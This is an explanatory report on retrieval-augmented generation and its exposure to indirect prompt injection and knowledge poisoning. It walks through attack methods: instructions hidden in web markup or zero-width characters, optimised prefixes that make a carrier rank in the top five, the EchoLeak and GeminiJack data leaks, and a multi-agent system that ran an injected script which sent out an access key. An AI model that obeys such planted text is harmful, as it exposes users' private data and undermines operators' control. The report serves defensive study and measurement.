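# Retrieval quality and prompt-injection exposure in retrieval-augmented generation

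## How retrieval brings outside text into a model's context

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, then gives a language model the text it found along with the user's question. The collection may be a company's internal files, a product's help pages or the open web. RAG lets a model answer from material that is newer or more private than its training data, and an operator can update the information available to the model by changing the documents, without retraining it.

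Retrieval also exposes the model to text by people whom neither the operator nor the user chose, and some of that text may contain instructions aimed at the model. Indirect prompt injection occurs when someone plants instructions in outside content and a model reads them while doing another person's task. The search determines how many pieces of outside text the model reads and how many of those the answer needs. Most teams care about retrieval quality because it affects accuracy and cost, but it also affects security.

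Suppose, as a running example, that an employee asks a staff assistant, "How do I claim my travel expenses?" The assistant searches the company's files and adds ten passages of 200 tokens each to the model's context (a token is a word or a piece of one). Two of the passages contain what the answer needs. The other eight cover related topics but don't help answer the question, such as passages from an old newsletter about business trips or a hotel brochure that a colleague saved to the shared drive. The model therefore processes 2,000 tokens but uses at most 400, and a stranger's instruction could be anywhere in the other 1,600.

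### From the collection to the answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the method and joined a trained text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into an offline phase that prepares the document collection and an online phase that runs for every question.

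The system splits each document offline into passages, the units it indexes and retrieves. Lewis and colleagues cut every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into non-overlapping 100-word chunks, 21 million in total. Once a passage is in the index, the system can retrieve it for any later question.

Online, a component called the retriever scores the collection against the query and returns the best matches. The older kind of scoring counts words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up one term for each query word t that occurs in passage d:

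score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length)]

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection, so "expenses" counts for more than "my". The constant k₁, commonly set to 1.2, limits the effect of repetition. At that setting, in a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, two occurrences by 1.375 and ten by about 1.96, and the multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. The constant b, usually 0.75, lowers the scores of long passages, which contain more words of every sort. BM25 is fast and easy to inspect, but it misses synonyms. A passage on "reimbursement of journey costs" shares no word with the employee's question and scores zero.

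Embedding similarity covers that gap. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The retriever that Lewis and colleagues used has one network for passages and another for queries, and scores a pair by the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their position-by-position products. The probability of retrieving passage z for query x is proportional to exp(d(z)ᵀq(x)), where d(z) and q(x) are the two embeddings. Since d(z) does not depend on the query, the system can compute it in advance, and an approximate search then finds the closest passages without scoring all 21 million. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

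The system computes each passage's list of numbers before anyone asks a question, so the list is only a rough guide to whether the passage answers it. Some systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and one passage together and gives the pair a finer score. Each pair needs a separate run of the model, so the reranker scores only the retriever's candidates, perhaps a hundred of them. Reranking is optional, and Lewis and colleagues got 44.5% of answers exactly right without it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. An earlier system with a reranker got 41.5%, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

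The system takes the k highest passages (the top-k) from the final ranking and adds them to the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. In the expenses example, k is 10. The context also includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and often the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available tools. Palanisamy and colleagues consider this assembly step a neglected weak point. Space is limited, so including one passage may push out a useful one, and the order of the passages and where the system cuts them off can also change the answer.

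The model then produces text, which in the simplest system is the answer. In other systems the text may be a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out, such as running another search or sending an email. A version of the staff assistant with tools could fill in and submit the claim form this way. The result of the call usually goes back into the context, and the model continues from there.

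No step in this sequence depends on who wrote a passage. BM25 counts words, embedding search compares meanings, and an ordinary reranker estimates relevance. Unless the operator adds a source check, the system uses the same criteria to rank the hotel's brochure and the finance department's policy for the ten places.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

When Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the retrieved passage in 2020, this step looked harmless. Their generator was a 400-million-parameter model, fine-tuned for each task. It could not call tools and had not been trained to follow free-form instructions. It also read one passage at a time, and the system combined the resulting probabilities afterwards. Present-day chat models are designed to follow instructions, and they read all k passages in one context, alongside the operator's rules.

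*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the application as evaluating F(p‖d), where F is the model, p the developer's prompt, d the outside data, and ‖ string concatenation. Whoever writes d can include instructions in it, and nothing in the combined string forces the model to treat them differently from those in p. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem in RAG chatbots, where the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message form a single stream of tokens and no mechanism at run time separates the trusted parts from the rest.

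Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on applications that query databases in the language SQL. In a carelessly written application, an attacker can type text into a web form that the database then executes as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that engineers who rely on this comparison will expect a cure that does not exist. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and the distinction between "instruction" and "data" is one that people impose on the text. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable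 deputy", after an older class of bug in which an attacker with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for him.

Developers can still mark outside text with delimiters, role labels or a plain-language warning, and they can train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. David C grants that such marking makes injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and labels as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary. They make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that any particular attack will fail.

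*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way and enforces no separation between them. It argues that the model cannot reliably determine from the shared representation where a piece of text came from, that the attention mechanism brings untrusted text into the same computation that steers the output, and that finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways to phrase an instruction. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention, so a model could still block all but one attempt in a million. The proof also does not apply to an architecture that enforces a separation. The paper recommends building one, much as software gradually contained buffer overflows (a memory bug) through layered defences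 and then safer languages. David C is less hopeful and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. On either view, some risk remains with today's models, and anyone running a system on them has to plan for it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and knowledge poisoning

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the chat box that contradict the operator's. A filter on user input can inspect those instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in outside text that the model reads, and needs no access to the chat box. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against real systems, including Bing's GPT-4 chat. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs,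 where an applicant hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The user here is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in a RAG system, one such document can reach every user whose question retrieves it. A filter on user input never inspects that document.

Knowledge poisoning means planting false content to change a model's answer without giving the model a new task. In the expenses example, an indirect injection would be an instruction in the hotel's brochure for the assistant to do something other than answer the employee. A poisoned passage would just contain a false deadline for claims, or a false address to send them to. The model would still do what the employee asked, but it would rely on false information.

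Defenders need to distinguish planted instructions from false information because they call for different checks. A detector that looks for commands will miss a false deadline. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not remove the deadline, because it is data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about tool calls, where hostile data can end up in the arguments even if the agent followed no planted instruction. A staff assistant that sends a claim to a false address would be an example.

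The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Ahmed and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for documents that contain planted instructions, which is indirect injection in this report's terms. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) defines prompt injection more broadly than most, as any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

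### What the 2026 OWASP list assumes

OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use as a checklist. In August 2026 it published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models, which hundreds of contributors produced using research on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranks first for the third edition in a row. The ninth entry, "vector and embedding weaknesses", covers RAG. That entry includes attackers who poison retrieval results, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced in partnership with OWASP.

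Prompt injection's first place on the OWASP list rests more on practitioners' judgement than on recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports, citing the text of the list, that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had rarely tried.

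OWASP's advice depends less on the ranking. OWASP tells developers to assume an attack will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, gave similar advice in September, when OWASP (2026) announced the new edition together with a standard for controlling agents. He said to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

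### The chain from carrier to harm

A carrier is a page or passage that contains an injected instruction. It can do damage in a RAG system only if five things happen in order.

1. The carrier exists in the collection. Someone has put it there, often through an ordinary channel: Ahmed and colleagues name product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages. In the example it is the brochure on the shared drive.
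2. The retriever returns it. The brochure has to match the employee's question well enough to be among the candidates.
3. The system admits it to the context. If the retriever returns a hundred candidates and the brochure comes fortieth after reranking, the model never reads it, because k is 10.
4. The model obeys it. When the model observably carries out the injected instruction, that is a hijack.
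5. Harm follows. Greshake and colleagues list theft of data, fraud, intrusion, the spread of malware, manipulated answers and loss of service.

At the fourth link, a model that reads an injected instruction can execute it, process it as part of the material, or ignore it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes these three responses. Most tests record only whether the model executed the instruction, so they treat the other two as equally safe. But a model that drops suspicious text may also drop content that the user needed, and a summary that omits it can still look plausible.

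Each link is conditional on the one before, so the probability of harm is the product of five probabilities and is zero if any of them is zero. Retrieval quality affects only the second and third. Whether a carrier exists depends on who can write to the collection. Whether the model obeys depends on its training and on how the developer marks outside text, and the size of the harm depends on what the system is allowed to do. David C recommends that designers put most of their effort into that last link, by setting fixed, non-AI limits on the system's actions, and less into keeping malicious text away from the model. He endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant with a hotel's brochure in its context could not submit anything in the employee's name.

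Better retrieval can still make an injected passage much less likely to reach the model. If the staff assistant admitted only the two passages that the answer needs, an injection in any of the other eight would be kept out. But the injection may be in one of the two. If someone has tampered with the expenses policy itself, that page is still the best match for the question, and a more accurate retriever will rank it higher.

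## How injected instructions come to be retrieved

In the expenses example, the retriever returns the hotel's brochure by mistake, because its topic is close to the question's. It returns the tampered policy because that document contains the answer. An attacker can also write a document designed to rank highly for the employee's question and plant it on the shared drive.

Better precision, meaning that a larger share of the passages the system admits are relevant, keeps out the brochure but not the policy. Whether it keeps out the document written to rank highly depends mostly on how closely the legitimate documents match the question and how many passages the system admits.

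### Injected instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts that found 15,300 confirmed injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 URLs. An assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day and reads ten random web pages for each would retrieve an affected page about once every ten days. Search engines don't pick pages at random, so the rate for a particular system could be much higher or lower.

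Most of these instructions are not serious attacks. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for common injection phrases. Most of the raw matches were harmless, such as security articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had the Gemini model judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page and then checked the results by hand. The remaining instructions included pranks, guidance from site owners on how an AI should summarise their pages, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

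The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no totals, so the growth may start from a very small base. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and takes this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

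These counts don't indicate the risk to a mailbox or a shared drive. An attacker can reach one company's assistant with a single document if the assistant indexes it and the retriever returns it for a question that people ask.

### When the needed page contains the instruction

An attacker can often add text to a page without controlling the rest of it, for example by posting a review on a product page, commenting under a set of instructions, or editing a shared document. If an assistant indexes the comments on an expenses policy along with the policy itself, a colleague's comment may end up in the same passage as the answer to a user's question.

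The added text may also be invisible to people. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that about 70% of the instructions in its sample were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as metadata and code comments. The retriever may rank such a page highly because of its visible content, and a relevance test would count this as a correct result.

Whether a model reads the instructions hidden in a page depends on the software that converts the page to text. A converter that drops code comments and metadata removes many of them, but one that turns everything into plain text keeps them and removes the signs that they were hidden. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* measured the effect in 5,200 experiments with 13 models and four ways of representing a page. Smaller models followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of cases when they read plain text, and less often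 when the format preserved the page's structure.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, built a benchmark for this route. It has 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in five kinds of place:

- spans that the page's code hides
- text positioned outside the visible screen
- image descriptions (alt text)
- accessibility labels for screen readers
- text that uses zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen

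About half of the pages are variants with a visible instruction, and every page has a harmless counterpart. The test system splits the pages into passages, retrieves five of them by default, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text. Guo and Wei ran it with BM25 and with embedding search, and with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of queries for which an automatic detector judges that the model followed the injected instruction.

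| Place of the instruction | ASR with no cleaning (%) | HTML cleaning (%) | Unicode cleaning (%) | All defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

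The models followed the injected instruction in about a quarter of cases even though they were prompted not to. HTML cleaning removes hidden elements and risky attributes but did almost nothing against zero-width characters. Unicode cleaning strips those characters and replaces look-alike letters but did almost nothing against hidden spans, so a builder needs both. The last column adds a rule that the model must cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer.

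The two kinds of cleaning only slightly reduced the system's performance. On pages without attacks, nDCG@10 fell from 0.598 to 0.589. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. But 49% of the attacks that still succeeded used visible instructions in the body of the page, which remain after hidden markup is removed.

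Guo and Wei also tested 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forum pages. With no defences, the attack success rate was 22.7% for fixed instructions and 28.9% for instructions adapted to get through. With all the defences, the rates fell to 4.3% and 5.4%.

An attack fails in this benchmark if the retriever misses the carrier or if the model ignores it, and Guo and Wei do not report the two separately. Small differences in the table also deserve little weight, because Guo and Wei report that human raters checked the detector on 1,200 answers but give counts that add up to 1,400. The large differences between the types of cleaning should still hold, because each type works on the kind of text it was built for and hardly at all on the others.

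### Writing a carrier to rank highly

Most earlier tests of indirect injection put the text carrying the instructions straight into the model's context, or arranged the task so that the system had to read it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security paper, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined whether an ordinary question would ever retrieve such text. They used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks. The collections range in size from about 26,000 scientific papers to 8.8 million web passages.

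Chang and colleagues drew 100 queries from each collection and planted a single carrier for each query. They then checked whether the carrier was among the five passages the system admits, which are those with embeddings most similar to the query's. Exposure@5 is the share of queries for which it was. Chang and colleagues call this recall@5 because the carrier is the only item they are looking for.

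The carrier told the model to give one fixed answer to any question and did not mention the topic of the query. On its own, it never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix, which they found by automated search. The search scored many candidate word sequences with the embedding model and kept those that brought the carrier closer to the query. The table gives exposure@5 for prefixes of three, five and ten tokens.

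| Collection | Content | 3 tokens (%) | 5 tokens (%) | 10 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 7.9 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| ArguAna | Arguments and counterarguments | 1.8 | 16.6 | 77.5 |
| TREC-COVID | Papers on COVID-19 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 87.6 |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 31.6 | 73.4 | 97.8 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia, with real search queries | 7.0 | 48.8 | 98.6 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia, for fact checking | 10.2 | 62.4 | 99.8 |
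| HotpotQA | Wikipedia, with two-step questions | 11.4 | 80.4 | 100 |
| SCIDOCS | Scientific papers | 24.0 | 78.2 | 100 |
| DBPedia | Descriptions of people, places and things | 45.8 | 91.4 | 100 |
| SciFact | Evidence for scientific claims | 77.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| NFCorpus | Medicine and nutrition | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | | 28.4 | 63.0 | 94.1 |

Results on the two hardest collections varied more between runs, by about 14 percentage points on MS MARCO and 8 on ArguAna. Prefixes of around 15 tokens typically raised exposure on these collections above 80%.

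Finding a prefix cost $0.21 per query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and at most $0.76 with the most expensive service tested. The attacker needs to be able to add one document to the collection and send texts to the same embedding model, but doesn't need to see the other documents. Because each prefix is built for one query, the attacker has to guess what people will ask, though the guess doesn't have to be exact. When Chang and colleagues reworded the queries, exposure fell by less than 10% on most collections, and prefixes built for several wordings at once made up the loss.

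Chang and colleagues built prefixes for eight embedding models on FiQA, from a small open one with 110 million parameters to large commercial ones, and exposure was close to 100% for all of them. So a team could switch to a newer model, measure better precision on ordinary questions, and still be vulnerable to this attack.

The attack works less well when the attacker builds the prefix on the wrong embedding model. A prefix built on the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five in only 10% of cases when the target used OpenAI's model. But prefixes transferred well between Qwen models, and those built on OpenAI's model reached the top five in 74% of cases on average across the models tested. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives some protection, which an attacker can remove by guessing well.

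Inspecting the passages for odd text did not stop the attack either. Carriers with a prefix had higher perplexity than normal documents, meaning their wording was less predictable to a language model, but a simple change to the carrier brought its perplexity below that of clean text. Hiding random words from the embedding model had a negligible effect, since a few surviving words of the prefix were often enough to get the carrier retrieved. With most of the embedding models, the prefix also worked when its words were scattered through the text, so a filter would have to check the whole passage.

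### Corpus competition

The size of a collection does not explain why some were harder to attack. FEVER has 5.4 million documents and an exposure of 99.8%, while the far smaller ArguAna has 77.5%. Chang and colleagues explain the difference by what they call corpus competition, which is the similarity between the query and the k-th best clean passage. With k set to 5, the system admits the carrier if

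sim(query, carrier) > sim(query, fifth-best clean passage)

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a number that is higher when the texts are closer in meaning. On NFCorpus the fifth-best clean passage had an average similarity of about 0.64, and the attack with a prefix never failed. On MS MARCO it averaged about 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and about 0.82 for those where it failed. MS MARCO has many passages that closely match each query, so the carrier needs a higher score to displace one.

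These figures fit the explanation, but they are averages over two groups of queries, and Chang and colleagues did not add or remove good passages to see whether exposure changed. Similarity scores also differ between embedding models, so an operator can't use 0.82 as a safe threshold.

The definition implies that a carrier is easier to retrieve when the system admits more passages. The tenth passage that the staff assistant admits may be the old newsletter, and a carrier only has to score higher than the newsletter on similarity. With k set to 2, the carrier would have to outscore one of the passages that contain the answer.

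Chang and colleagues kept k at 5 throughout, but they also report the carrier's mean reciprocal rank, which scores it 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 outside the top five. This limits how often the carrier could have ranked first. On MS MARCO, the mean was 0.55 and the exposure 74%. Even if every retrieved carrier that missed first place came fifth, the carrier ranked first for at most about half of the queries. On ArguAna, it ranked first for at most about 31%, against an exposure of 77.5% in the top five. On DBPedia, it ranked first for at least 94%, so admitting a single passage would have made almost no difference. Reducing k therefore helps mainly where the honest passages are strong.

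### Why copying the question works on some collections

An attacker could skip the automated search and put the expected question in front of the instruction. When Chang and colleagues tested this for comparison, it did worse than the optimised prefixes, and on ArguAna the carrier reached the top five for only about 20% of queries. The same method had worked very well in earlier research on knowledge poisoning, however.

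That research began with attacks on the retriever alone. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues showed that a few planted passages could mislead embedding search across many queries (recounted in *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026). PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a complete RAG system. Its planted passage began with a chosen question, so that the retriever would return it, followed by false information meant to make the model answer wrongly. Later attacks made the system refuse to answer, push a particular opinion or leak data.

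Chang and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage per question, using an older embedding model called Contriever for retrieval and LLaMA-2-7B to answer. The planted passage reached the top five for 99% of queries on Natural Questions, 97% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. LLaMA-2-7B gave the attacker's answer for 58%, 61% and 64% of queries respectively, compared with 3% to 7% without a planted passage. When they planted the false passages without the question in front, the passages reached the top five for 56% of queries on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA.

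Copying the question into a passage is less likely to get it retrieved when the rest of the passage is about something else. An embedding summarises the whole passage, and many models compute it by pooling over all the tokens. If an attacker puts a ten-word question in front of a ninety-word instruction on another subject, only a tenth of the words concern the question's topic. A false claim about the topic is already similar to the question, and copying the question increases that similarity. The optimised prefixes work even with an unrelated instruction because the search that produces them picks words with an unusually strong effect on the embedding.

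Retrieval also depends on the other passages competing to match the query. Each HotpotQA question combines facts from two articles, so an honest passage tends to match only half of it, while a false passage written for the question can match all of it. That may be why the false text was retrieved without help. Competition is stronger on ArguAna, where the queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words and the collection contains many other arguments on the same subjects.

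Copying the user's question also works less well if the system rewrites the question before searching, as agents often do. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests with an email agent, a carrier that began with the user's exact question reached the top five results in only 56% of cases, while one with an optimised prefix reached them every time.

An auditor should therefore be careful with the finding that unoptimised text was never retrieved, because it applies to a bare instruction with no relevant text around it. A brochure, email or web page usually has its own topic, and a retriever can return it for a question on that topic even if the attacker knows nothing about embeddings.

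### From the top five to a hijack

Chang and colleagues also ran complete systems to see what happens once the carrier is in the context. In plain RAG, one carrier with a prefix made most of the 11 open models tested give the attacker's fixed answer on nearly all the collections.

For the agent tests, Chang and colleagues used the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails. They generated ten questions from one employee's mail, planted one email for each question, and repeated every test five times with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The retriever returned the planted email in nearly every run, but the harm depended heavily on the rest of the system. A single GPT-4o agent ran the attacker's script in 2% to 4% of runs. A system that divided the work among several GPT-4o agents ran it in 72% to 80% of runs, and the script sent out a private access key. They suspect that the agent that ran code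 trusted the request because it came from another agent, and never saw the email or the user's question.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may follow injected instructions less often. The retrieval results should stay valid for longer because they depend on the embedding model and the collection, and depend on the answering model only if it rewrites the query.

A larger gap is that Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search. They did not combine it with BM25 (hybrid retrieval) or add a reranker, and they acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. A reranker could give a low score to a passage that has the right embedding but no useful content.

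CRAFT, a system by Bigdeli and colleagues, gives a reason not to count on this. It trains a language model to write fluent sentences that raise a document's rank. In tests on MS MARCO and two related search benchmarks, it moved a large share of the target documents into the top ten. It worked against cross-encoders, the common type of reranker, and against rankers built on large language models. Bigdeli and colleagues were concerned with advertising, political material and misinformation, and did not study instructions aimed at a model. Their tests show that rerankers can be made to overrate a document's relevance, but do not measure how often a reranker would let through a carrier like those of Chang and colleagues.

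### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

Researchers have shown two products retrieving injected instructions in response to ordinary questions. One was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats, which had a flaw called EchoLeak. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, and when the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email and put private data in the address of an image. The employee's browser then leaked the data by loading the image automatically. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the security firm Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

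Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim Labs got Copilot to retrieve an email containing injected instructions. The researchers sent one long email with sections on many workplace topics, such as leave and the induction of new staff, and repeated the instructions in each section. They expected Copilot to split the email into passages that would match different questions, whereas an email on one topic would match only a narrow set. They did not optimise the wording for an embedding model, because they didn't know which one Copilot used, or even whether it searched by embeddings.

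With this method, Copilot retrieved the email when the researchers asked about various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate. Because one email can supply many of the passages in an index, an auditor who counts documents can underestimate exposure. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before the model read them, but it missed this email because the instructions were phrased as if for a human reader.

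GeminiJack was a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, which the security firm Noma found in 2025. In Noma's example, an attacker shares a document about budgets that contains hidden instructions. When any employee asks the assistant to show the company's budgets, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Google confirmed Noma's description. The document only had to match the topic of the employee's request, and neither this article nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* mentions any effort to raise its rank. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the fix changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems.

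A retriever that ranks by topic would rank both carriers highly. A stricter test would check whether a passage contains information that answers the question. Such a test might have removed the EchoLeak passages, which had a relevant heading followed by instructions and no real guidance. It would be less likely to remove a planted budget document with plausible figures, because a genuine budget document would look the same.

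## Measuring retrieval precision

Precision is the share of admitted passages that are relevant. An operator can use it to judge how much of the text the model reads is unnecessary for the answer. Software can't calculate precision from the search results alone, because someone first has to decide which passages are relevant. Relevance isn't always obvious, for example when a brochure covers the question's topic but doesn't answer the question.

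### Building a test

A retrieval test needs a fixed copy of the collection, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, which record the relevant passages for each query. NVIDIA, which publishes embedding models, advises teams to build a labelled test set that reflects what they see in production, because a public benchmark may not represent their workload and can give them false confidence. For the staff assistant, the queries should be questions from its own logs, as employees typed them, including some with no answer in the company's files.

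Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB*, which announces a set of public retrieval tests, gives a minimum of 50 queries and 1,000 documents for each dataset. If a system finds a relevant passage for 40 of 50 queries, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to detect a broken index but not to choose between two retrievers whose scores differ by a few percentage points.

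Judges also need a written rule for what counts as relevant. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a long-running series of shared search tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its queries typically have a title, a description and a detailed narrative, according to *P2*, notes on a talk by the BEIR benchmark's lead author. The narrative for the expenses question could define relevant passages as those that explain how to submit a claim, which receipts to attach or when the deadline is, and exclude passages about booking a trip. This would rule out the hotel's brochure, which a judge might otherwise accept.

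Nobody can judge every passage in a large collection for every query, so TREC uses pooling. The organisers run several different retrievers, merge their top results into a pool, and judge only the passages in it. The usual scoring treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant, so a new retriever can lose points for finding a good passage that none of the earlier ones found.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 830 difficult research questions and 100,195 web documents. When the researchers added about 9.7 million unjudged pages, the nDCG@10 of their best embedding model fell from 20.3 to 16.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of the new pages may have been useful and counted as irrelevant only because no one had judged them. But the accuracy of an agent using this retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so at least some of the new pages were probably real distractions.

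Missing judgments are a bigger problem for recall than for precision. To calculate recall, an operator must know every relevant passage in the collection, including those that no retriever found. Precision only requires judgments of the passages the system admitted. With 50 queries and ten passages each, that is at most 500 judgments, which one person could make in a few days.

Building a large public test takes much more work. Chen and colleagues started with 1,266 questions with answers but no source pages. They had OpenAI's o3 model search for pages that supported each part of the answer. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the results, marking the exact text that supported each clue and searching for more pages where the evidence was incomplete. The annotators agreed over 80% of the time, and Chen and colleagues kept 830 questions. To make the test harder, they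 also ran Google searches on parts of each question and added the results as "hard negatives", pages that look relevant but aren't evidence.

Less careful relevance judgments can make precision look better than it is. BRIGHT is a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with their evidence. For part of it, annotators followed the links in good StackExchange answers, split each linked page into passages, and labelled those passages relevant. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had experts check the labels after an initial screening found that a sizeable share of the passages were only weakly related to the question. A retriever that returned one of the weakly related passages would have received full credit for text that the answer didn't need.

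### Human and model judges

Because human judging is slow, many teams have a language model label the passages. Elastic's *Evaluating search relevance part 1* recommends this as an aid to search engineers. In TREC's 2024 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues compared fully manual judging with three methods that used a model to varying degrees. The fully automatic labels ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order as the manual labels, but the human judges were stricter than the model.

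A lenient judge does little harm if the aim is to pick the better of two retrievers, since it raises both scores. Leniency matters more in estimating exposure, which requires knowing how many of the ten admitted passages are unnecessary. If the judge accepts the brochure and the newsletter, measured precision rises from 0.20 to 0.40, but the model answering the question still reads the same text.

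Attackers can also exploit the kinds of mistakes model judges make. In *LLMs Can Be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi and colleagues inserted the words of a query into random and irrelevant passages, and many of the models they tested tended to label those passages relevant. An attacker who copies the user's question into a carrier to get the carrier retrieved may also fool the judge.

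Changing the judge can also change a score. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) used a newer model to regrade answers that Chen and colleagues had released. One GPT-5 agent's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.0% on the same answers. This test graded answers, not passages, but an auditor who changes the relevance judge between two measurements can expect similar shifts. It is safer to keep the judge fixed, label a random sample of passages by hand, and report how often the model and the person disagreed in each direction.

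### Precision, recall and rank

In the expenses example, the assistant admits ten passages, and the two relevant ones are at ranks 1 and 4. Suppose the collection has a third relevant passage, about claims in foreign currency, which the retriever missed.

- Precision@k is the number of relevant passages in the top k, divided by k.
- Recall@k is the same number divided by all the relevant passages in the collection.
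- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.
- nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each relevant passage in the top ten a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), adds up the credits, and divides by the total for a perfect ranking.

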